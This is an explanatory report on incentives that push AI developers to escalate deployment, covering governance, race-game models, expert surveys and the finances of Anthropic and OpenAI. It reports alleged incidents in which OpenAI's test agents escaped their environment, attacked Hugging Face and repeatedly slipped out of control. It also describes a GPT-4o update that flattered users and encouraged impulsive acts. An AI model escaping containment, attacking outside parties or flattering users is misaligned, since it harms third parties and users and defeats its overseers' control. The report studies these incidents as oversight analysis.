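# Incentives that push AI deployment to escalate, and how overseers can see them

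## What escalation in AI deployment means and who is supposed to oversee it

Escalation in AI deployment is any step that raises the capability, autonomy, reach or stakes of an AI system in use faster than the evidence of its safety grows. Deployment means putting a trained model to work, whether for the public, for a business customer or inside the company that built it. A bank that extends a fraud-detection model to ten more branches after a year of good results has expanded its use of AI without escalating. The same expansion would be escalation if the bank's testers had found errors they could not explain a week earlier. Escalation has a separate meaning in the study of war, where it refers to an armed conflict becoming more violent.

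Whoever escalates AI deployment often gains from it while other people carry much of the risk. An incentive conflict exists when the choice that benefits the decision-maker is worse for the people it affects. Societies usually respond by having a board, regulator, legislature or court check the decision-maker. AI has such overseers, but they depend heavily on AI companies for information.

### Four forms of escalation

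The most visible form is the release of a stronger model. Developers, the organisations that train models, announce their releases, and outsiders can respond. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to stagger the launch of its GPT-5.6 model customer by customer because of security concerns. The government can make such a request only if it knows a launch is coming.

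Changes to an AI agent's permissions attract less notice. An agent is a program that uses a model to act, such as by running code, sending messages or spending money, and its owner can give it more access without changing the model. A coding agent that could only propose changes in March but can merge them without review in April has become more consequential, even though its published test scores have not changed.

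A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a model in its own products or operations, can also move the model into a riskier setting, say from marketing copy to medical advice. Evidence from one setting is often a poor guide to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an experiment on models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable versions.

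Finally, a developer can rely on a new model in its own work before anyone outside has seen it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The paper distinguishes this from development, when people are still building the system and it does no real work. A model often runs with fewer safeguards internally. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. Outsiders lose their usual warning signs, because an internal system produces no customer complaints, press coverage or tests by independent researchers.

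*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that developers may have strong commercial and strategic reasons to keep their most advanced systems inside the company permanently. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading US developers, hold unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. By November 2026, people in and around both companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, or whether to train new ones at all. Reserving a model for internal use keeps it from customers who would misuse it, but the company would still be giving its strongest system wide permissions in the place where outsiders see least. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

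### Who answers to whom

In an ordinary company, staff answer to executives, who answer to a board of directors, which answers to shareholders. Regulators and courts hold all of them to the law. Anthropic and OpenAI have deliberately changed this chain.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. On matters put to stockholders at large, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close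 reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that is supposed to check them.

OpenAI's for-profit company answers to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general investigated the company's restructuring for a year and a half, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) lists prioritizing safety among the concessions the office won. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page hostile to the company, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit's board. As foundation directors, those nine oversee decisions they helped make at the company. One of the other two is the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and serves on the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees risk management. In *Personal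 statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Governments both investigate AI developers and deploy AI themselves. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reported in October 2026 that California had subpoenaed OpenAI, a day after news that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up its own probe of several developers. When governments deploy AI, including for national security, their overseers are bodies such as legislatures and courts. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, from August 2026, OpenAI offers such bodies tools, training and expertise. They may well need the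 help, but one of the technology's makers would then be teaching them how to check it.

### A release decision in numbers

Economists have several terms for what goes wrong in these relationships. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. A principal is someone who delegates a task, and an agent, in economics, is the person or firm that carries it out. Shareholders are the principals of a chief executive, and problems start when the executive's interests diverge from theirs. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will pay for the damage. Information asymmetry means that one side knows things the other needs to know and cannot easily find out. It makes the other problems harder to fix, because people cannot penalise risks they are unaware of.

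A hypothetical developer must choose between releasing a model now and testing it for three more months. Releasing now would earn the firm an extra $200 million. It would also add a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of harm, of which the firm would bear a tenth.

| | Gain from releasing now | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $200 million | 1% of $5 billion = $50 million | +$150 million |
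| Everyone else | none | 1% of $45 billion = $450 million | −$450 million |
| Society as a whole | $200 million | 1% of $50 billion = $500 million | −$300 million |

A firm that considers only its own expected profit will release the system even if its staff have interpreted the tests and done the calculations correctly.

With the other figures fixed, the firm profits from early release as long as the added risk of an accident is below 4% ($200 million divided by $5 billion), but society benefits only if the risk is below 0.4%. Between those values, the firm's interest conflicts with the public's. At a risk of 1%, the firm would have to bear more than 40% of the harm before waiting became more profitable. A law that doubled its share from a tenth to a fifth would raise its expected losses by $50 million but would not change its choice.

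Some of the assumptions are contestable. The table counts the firm's $200 million as a benefit to society, which overstates the benefit if the firm merely takes that money from a rival. In that case, society's expected loss approaches $500 million. The table also leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. If three months of earlier access gave them more than $300 million of that extra value, early release would be the right choice. In practice, the overseer isn't given the 1% figure. The firm's testers may have a rough range, and the regulator may have no estimate. The same split can also occur inside the firm, where a product manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's launch may bear almost none of the $5 billion.

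### Pressure, decision and result

An overseer who investigates this release may need to see the pressure, the decision or the result, and evidence of one is poor evidence of the others. The pressure includes who gains and by when: the $200 million, a rival's launch date and the manager's bonus. The decision includes what people knew when they chose and who overruled whom, for example which executive refused a tester's request for three more months. The result is what the system did.

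If an early release carries a 1% risk of an accident, it will pass without one 99 times in 100. An overseer who watches only results will therefore almost always see a clean record and learn almost nothing about whether the choice was sound. Judging a firm by the pressure it faces can make it look more reckless than it is, since a firm with $200 million at stake may still decide to wait. Records of the decision would settle the matter, but the company holds them, and an overseer gets them, if at all, through disclosure laws, outside audits or employees who talk. This limits Christiano's standard of externally verifiable behaviour, because when the danger is a rare disaster, the behaviour that matters most is a choice that people make in private.

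A California lawsuit against OpenAI touches all three: the result, the decision and the pressure. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains allegations, not findings. It alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so an outsider saw the result first. On the decision, the state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, without the safeguards of its public models, and ignored or missed earlier signs of escape. On the pressure, it alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and speed ahead of safety, which is a broad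 charge and probably the hardest of these to prove.

OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the state, it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If so, the attorney general knows how often OpenAI lost control but very little about the decisions behind those incidents. The harm also occurred during testing, before any release, and affected a company that had no say in the test.

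### Market failures and what experts make of them

Bengio and colleagues call the kind of conflict in the release example a market failure, in which the cost of developing a product does not reflect its full cost to society. When harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, a company has less reason to spend money on preventing it. Their example is AI that produces sexual images of people without consent, which harms the victims psychologically and socially. Competition also discourages caution, because a developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. Governments may face a similar trade-off if they believe other countries are not taking comparable precautions.

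Liability law could make the company pay for the harm. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear whether existing law will do so, because a victim may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread over the developer, the builder of the application, the deployer and the user. In the example, nobody knows whether the firm's share is a tenth. The firm also can't be sure of the 1%, because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. The account is a careful, hedged synthesis, and it does not measure how much any of these failures changes what companies do.

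Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put numbers on expert opinion. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. (The $50 billion accident above would fall into a gap in this scale, since the level below stops at $10 billion, a flaw that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge.)

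One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to build and deploy AI for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its mean severity was 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. Its mean probability of catastrophe was lower than theirs, at 16.6% (95% interval 12.0 to 21.6) against 21.5% and 21.0%. Those estimates assume that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific precautions. If they took "pragmatic", cost-effective precautions, the estimated probability was 7% for competitive dynamics and 12% for each of the other two.

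Some participants did think racing could be managed. One proposed that developers form a mutual insurer and police each other through it, but was less sure about rivalry between states. Another expected market forces to push firms to release models even when they knew outsized harm was probable, as in the car and chemical industries. The drop to 7% does not settle which view is right. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the precautions short, so participants may have had quite different policies in mind.

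The 16.6% figure is better read as a measure of specialists' concern than as a forecast. Only 68 participants claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled generalist forecasters do. The percentages for the listed risks can't be added together, because racing would do much of its damage through other items on the list, such as a cyberattack.

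The experts agreed more firmly about who is exposed. They rated users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for them to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues call this separation of exposure from responsibility a form of moral hazard, which stretches the term a little. Airline passengers are also exposed to dangers that only others can control, and that alone does not make airlines reckless. Moral hazard arises when those in control take more risk because they escape enough of the consequences. In aviation, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability keep this from happening too often. Saeri and colleagues judge that comparable mechanisms for AI are still emerging or absent.

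## How competition leads developers to take risks they would rather avoid

The firm in the release example moved early because other people would bear most of the harm. A race can even lead each developer to take a risk that leaves it worse off by its own judgment. Some industry leaders describe their position in roughly these terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would call for a pause, provided that all his competitors were certain to stop as well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

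Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation of why people might not slow down even if they would all like to. People disagree about whether it is the right explanation for AI.

### A race between two players

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, gives perhaps the plainest version of the argument. In its model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice.

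Exactly one country gets to AGI first. It receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. And if either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for disasters such as losing control of the system. A country's expected payoff is then:

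| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Be cautious** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival accelerates, a country bears the cost c whether or not it accelerates too, because the rival has already caused it. Its payoff from accelerating is higher by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive. A country that expects its rival to accelerate should therefore do the same, however large c is.

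If the rival is cautious, accelerating raises the country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x. That improvement is also worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but here the country's own choice causes the cost c, so accelerating is worthwhile only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

When it is greater, acceleration is a dominant strategy, meaning each country's best choice whatever the other does. Both countries accelerate, and each ends up worse off by c than if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is greater, the countries are in a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither country gains by changing course alone. In one, both are cautious, and in the other, both accelerate. Both countries prefer the cautious one.

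Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The head start is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. A country's payoffs for two values of c are:

| | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| It is cautious alone | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

When c is 10, a country does better to accelerate whether its rival is cautious (66 against 60 for holding back) or accelerates (50 against 34). Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. When c is 25, a country does better to hold back if its rival is cautious (60 against 51 for accelerating), but it still does better to accelerate if its rival does (35 against 19).

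Caution is then the better choice for a country only if it thinks the probability that its rival will be cautious is above 16/25, or 64%. If c were 100, a probability above 16% would be enough. In this model, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain but never guarantees it.

That last result depends on the questionable assumption that both countries suffer the harm c if either accelerates, even when the cautious country wins the race. If the harm instead followed only when an accelerated system arrived first, a cautious country could avert some of the danger by winning. In the example, caution would then become the best choice against any rival once c passed about 53.

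Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion using a different model. In their model, two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. The two main patterns of play are racing and mutual restraint. Only racing is an equilibrium when the disaster risk is low, both are at intermediate risk, and only restraint is at high risk. The leading firm can lower the danger on its own by pausing until safety research or its rival catches up.

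### When the players choose again and again

Developers choose their pace repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known end, players can have a reason to hold back because others can punish them later if they don't. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to hold back in that round, so nobody does in the one before, and so on back to the start. The arrival of AGI would end the game, so developers could no longer punish a rival for racing ahead.

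Abraham and colleagues therefore suppose that in each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p. They examine a "grim trigger" strategy, under which both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. In the example with c at 10, the country that accelerates first gains its advantage of 16 only if AGI arrives in that round, before the other can respond. Accelerating also makes the loss of 10 certain in the long run. Ignoring the players' payoffs in the meantime, accelerating first is not worthwhile if the chance of AGI in any one round is below 62.5%. If that chance is 10%, the expected advantage is only 1.6.

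A round here is effectively the time a rival takes to notice and react. The longer a developer can hide its acceleration, the more likely it is to reach AGI within the round, and the weaker the threat of punishment becomes.

Money earned before AGI arrives can break an agreement to stay cautious. Keep the chance of AGI at 10% a round, and suppose that in every round without AGI two cautious players earn 1 each, two accelerating players earn 2 each, and a lone accelerator earns 3. Over the whole game, each player can expect 69 if both are cautious and 68 if both accelerate. But a player who breaks the agreement can expect 70.5, so the grim trigger no longer deters them. This case is worrying for commercial AI because developers sell each model on the way to the next.

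### From countries to firms

RAND's model leaves companies out, on the assumption that governments steer them. Its logic applies wherever there is a prize for coming first and a harm that falls on winner and loser alike, and firms may well face both. The numbers would be different for firms, though, in some ways that make a race harder to stop. A catastrophe harms a country's whole population, but a firm can lose no more than it is worth. A firm that counted only 40% of a shared harm of 25 would behave as if c were 10, which turns the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

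Other differences make restraint more likely. Firms are subject to governments, which can impose the same rule on all of them. Second place may also be worth more where several companies can sell similar products, and this higher B shrinks the advantage of winning. The assumption of exactly two players fits firms worst.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model any number of firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

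They find that when the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though they can expect to lose from the arrival of AGI. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain.

As an invented example, suppose each firm values winning the race to build AGI at 100 and doom at −100. With two firms and a 10% chance of doom, each has an even chance of winning if doom is avoided, so its expected value is 0.9 × 50 − 10 = 35. With five firms and a 20% chance of doom, each firm's expected value is 0.8 × 20 − 20 = −4. Every firm would then prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one quits, the other four carry on. Even if its departure cut the chance of doom to 18%, its expected value would fall from −4 to −18, because it would give up its chance of winning but still face most of the danger. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that such firms "may as well participate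 and hope to be the one that wins."

The critical size also affects whether restricting computing power reduces risk. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a crowded market this also raises the risk, but in a small one it can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few competitors.

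### Whether more rivals make the race worse

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its own technology, and the loosest choice sets the chance of catastrophe for everyone. Competition still creates the danger, but the danger is greatest with two competitors, at least when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. With more competitors, a slight loosening by one player is less likely to change who wins, so each has less reason to try it.

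The two models differ on the effect of an extra competitor. In the earlier one, a newcomer who is no more reckless than the others adds no danger of its own. In the later one, splitting the resources among more firms raises the industry's total speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) mostly supports the later result, finding that more developers raise the overall risk in the cases it works through. The case for a more concentrated industry thus depends on how danger adds up across firms, which nobody has measured. In Polborn's earlier model, the player keenest to win also determines how much restraint is possible, so overseers achieve nothing by persuading the moderate ones.

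Gan also tries to estimate the size of these effects. In his scenario, three developers race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule fixed the share of computing power that each could spend on making models more capable, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

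The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that his developers would choose that pace. We therefore cannot use his model to learn whether real developers race. It is more useful for separating the effect of the contest for the prize from the effect of each developer's neglect of the danger it creates for the others. On average, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. So developers in the model would still go too fast even if they took full account of the danger to one another.

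### What one firm's promise can achieve

According to UChicago Harris, a firm in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can sometimes gain by committing to a slower and safer path. If rivals believe the commitment, they should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Executives who call for regulation while spending billions on the race may have a similar, innocent reason, because a common rule would relieve the pressure on all of them. They may also have a less innocent one, since Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

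In Gan's model, when one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. He adds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize works, so they might not slow at all if the prize were different. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, a firm's promise to be cautious doesn't change what its rival does. A firm that keeps the promise gets a payoff of 34, and its rival gets 66.

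### Whether racing is rational

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the usual label in response to people such as the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". In the post's model, nothing changes if nobody builds the technology, but a side that builds it alone either wins or brings doom on everyone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is a losing bet once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which each hunter will go after the stag only if they can rely on the other to join.

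Amodei and Elon Musk, who leads a rival developer, have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. The post argues that, on those figures, an agreement to hold back could be stable once each side was sure the other would keep to it. This challenges RAND's analysis less than the post's title suggests, since Abraham and colleagues also find a coordination game when the danger is large enough. The two analyses disagree about which values to put into the model, and those values depend on who is deciding. An executive who hopes that AI will cure ageing in time to benefit may rate winning very highly.

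Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in the racers' interest. They think advocates of racing underrate its dangers, which include nuclear instability and safety research that comes too late to help. They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. In RAND's terms, they are arguing that c is larger and A − B smaller than advocates suppose, and both differences make a coordination game more likely. Finally, they argue that cooperation, perhaps with careful deterrence, offers much of what racing promises at a lower risk.

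This seems to me the part on which their conclusion depends.

In a coordination game, a developer that expects its rivals to race does best by racing too, even if it accepts everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about the danger. Their argument gives developers a strong reason to seek an agreement, but a much weaker reason to slow down before they reach one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reply furthest. It treats a launch like a financial option that a firm can use now or hold for later, and identifies a "suicide region" in which firms rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The size of a shared catastrophe does not deter them, because a firm that waits will suffer it too if a rival causes it.

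The paper does find a use for private liability, a cost that falls only on the firm that takes the risk. With RAND's numbers and a shared cost c of 10, mutual caution becomes stable if any firm that accelerates also expects a private penalty above 6. A penalty above 16 makes caution the best choice even against a rival that races, which no increase in c can do.

Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but the paper argues that liability could still help prevent one, because the same failure, a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could instead cause a survivable accident. A firm cannot tell beforehand which it will be, so fear of paying for the survivable accident would discourage it from risking either. This works only if the firm expects a court to trace the harm to it and has enough money to pay.

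A different objection is that safety helps firms sell their products, because customers do not want products that leak their data or give dangerous advice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident. Work on safety is often hard to tell apart from work on quality. RAND's model can accommodate this, because a cautious firm with a better product has a higher x. In the example with c at 10, raising x from 0.3 to just above 0.375 ends the prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues themselves note that haste might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the firms that rushed.

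The insurance paper does not extend this optimism to rare catastrophes. Customers can't easily reward a firm for preventing something that has never happened, and the paper argues that developers neglect the research needed to understand such risks. It cites a growing number of reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Commercial pressure may therefore make AI safer in everyday use while doing little to prevent the harms that the race models describe.

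### People in experimental races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs, who each played a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid 1.4 units more, whatever the rival chose. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, and it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it.

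A player who won or tied could still lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would finish with 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Participants still chose Unsafe often in all three groups.

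Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions in advance, but the predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that participants imitated their rivals. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just done so.

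The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of a participant's lead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. These patterns came from a search made after the main predictions had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

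Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment leaves out the shared catastrophe at the centre of the models. 44% of the participants were from South Africa, recruited through a website for paid studies, whereas an AI executive answers to investors and a board and has months to decide.

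Role-playing games offer richer situations than models, but less control. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which people act out an AI race. Gruetzemacher, who works on the game, told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. Players sometimes prioritise safety when they treat it as part of national security. Such games can give people ideas they would not get from a model, but the organisers' choice of scenario may affect what players do.

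### What would count as evidence from real developers

In RAND's models, the players know the payoffs and agree about the danger. Real developers don't know the payoffs and disagree about the danger, so a firm whose leaders put the chance of disaster at 1% may race against one whose leaders put it at 20%. The models also treat each firm as one decision-maker, although its safety and sales staff may want different things.

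Developers' public statements are easy to find, but they are weak evidence that developers would rather avoid these risks. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing development so that safety research could catch up, and that Hassabis, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon voiced support. Firms in a coordination game might be expected to say this, but so might firms that want to look responsible and doubt that others will agree to slow down.

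Release dates are not much better evidence of competitive pressure. Developers that launch models within the same few weeks may be reacting to one another, or they may have received the same new chips at about the same time. Internal schedules would be more informative. Suppose a developer cut its planned safety tests from eight weeks to three after a rival unexpectedly announced a launch. If similar projects that faced no such surprise kept to their plans, competition would be the most likely cause.

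An agreement in which the leading developers accepted a limit on speed, with reliable checks on compliance but no penalties, could provide a sharper test. If they were in a coordination game, they would have little reason to break the limit as long as the checks showed that the others were complying, whereas in a one-off prisoner's dilemma each would break it at the first opportunity. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, cannot serve as that test because, as Gan points out, it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

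## How money and internal rules press on a developer's release decisions

The race models treat a developer as a single player choosing its speed. In a real company, people decide whether to release a particular model on a particular date, often after colleagues have signed contracts and made promises to investors on the assumption that it will be released then. Testers can ask for more time, but whether they get it depends partly on the company's finances and partly on its internal rules.

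### Computing bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic's finances are easier to examine, because a US company must publish its accounts before it sells shares to the public. The company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). About 80% of that came from businesses that pay by usage.

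Anthropic has also promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it must pay for much of that even if its customers use little of it. Leased chips bring the total to as much as $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts it at roughly $800 billion. As of June 2026, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Much of the company's revenue comes from customers who can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

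In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments. Lawyers write the risk sections of such filings to cover every misfortune, so the sentence alone is weak evidence. Third-quarter revenue illustrates the pressure better. It rose 45% on the previous quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow growth by Anthropic's standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slow growth largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with rivals', while others attribute it to the season. If he is right, a developer whose models fall behind can see its revenue growth slow in its next quarterly accounts.

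The hypothetical firm in the release example stood to gain $200 million by skipping three months of tests. At Anthropic's present size, the sum could be larger. If going three months without a new model cost it 5% of a quarter's revenue (an invented figure), it would lose $840 million. With the example's other figures unchanged, the firm would profit from an early release if the added risk of an accident was below 16.8%, while the threshold for society would be about 1.7%.

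However, Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic has $131 billion in cash on hand and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It can therefore afford to hold a model back for a quarter, but its commitments make a long pause expensive, especially if its rivals don't pause too.

OpenAI's published figures are less detailed and look worse. The company spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. It filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, when it was worth $852 billion according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, and by December it had lowered both targets and postponed the public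 offering, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A financial adviser spoke of "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, which also draws on the Financial Times.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest revenue figure | $16.8 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $13 billion (all of 2025) |
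| Valuation | About $1.75 trillion (close of first trading day, 19 November 2026) | $1.25 trillion (sought in current fundraising) |
| Latest fundraising | $81.3 billion in its share offering | About $11 billion secured of up to $20 billion |
| Public share offering | November 2026 | Expected in the first half of 2027 |

Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that both companies face pressure to keep producing better models to justify such valuations. That is plausible, but her evidence is the size of the sums and the opinions of people in and around the industry. She does not identify a launch that either company rescheduled because of this pressure. A coming share offering can also make managers more careful, since a serious accident just before the sale could cost the company billions. Without evidence such as an OpenAI launch schedule that changed when fundraising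 went badly, we cannot tell whether fundraising affects launches or only coincides with them.

Staff also have a personal interest in growth. Under the terms Anthropic (2026) announced for its offering, existing holders would sell about 23.6 million of the 825 million shares, at $70 to $78 each. The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn* (2026) names the seven co-founders as the sellers, which would make the shares they were selling worth $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion. Anthropic later enlarged the offering to 980 million shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so an employee with 20,000 shares would have gained about $283,000 on paper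 over the offering price.

The founders may care less about their equity than its value suggests. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that all of them had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Equity is still the hardest of these pressures to detect, because an engineer who favours a launch for the money may well write the same memo as one who favours it on the merits.

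### An update that users liked

The clearest case of a commercial signal deciding a launch is a small update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the following week.

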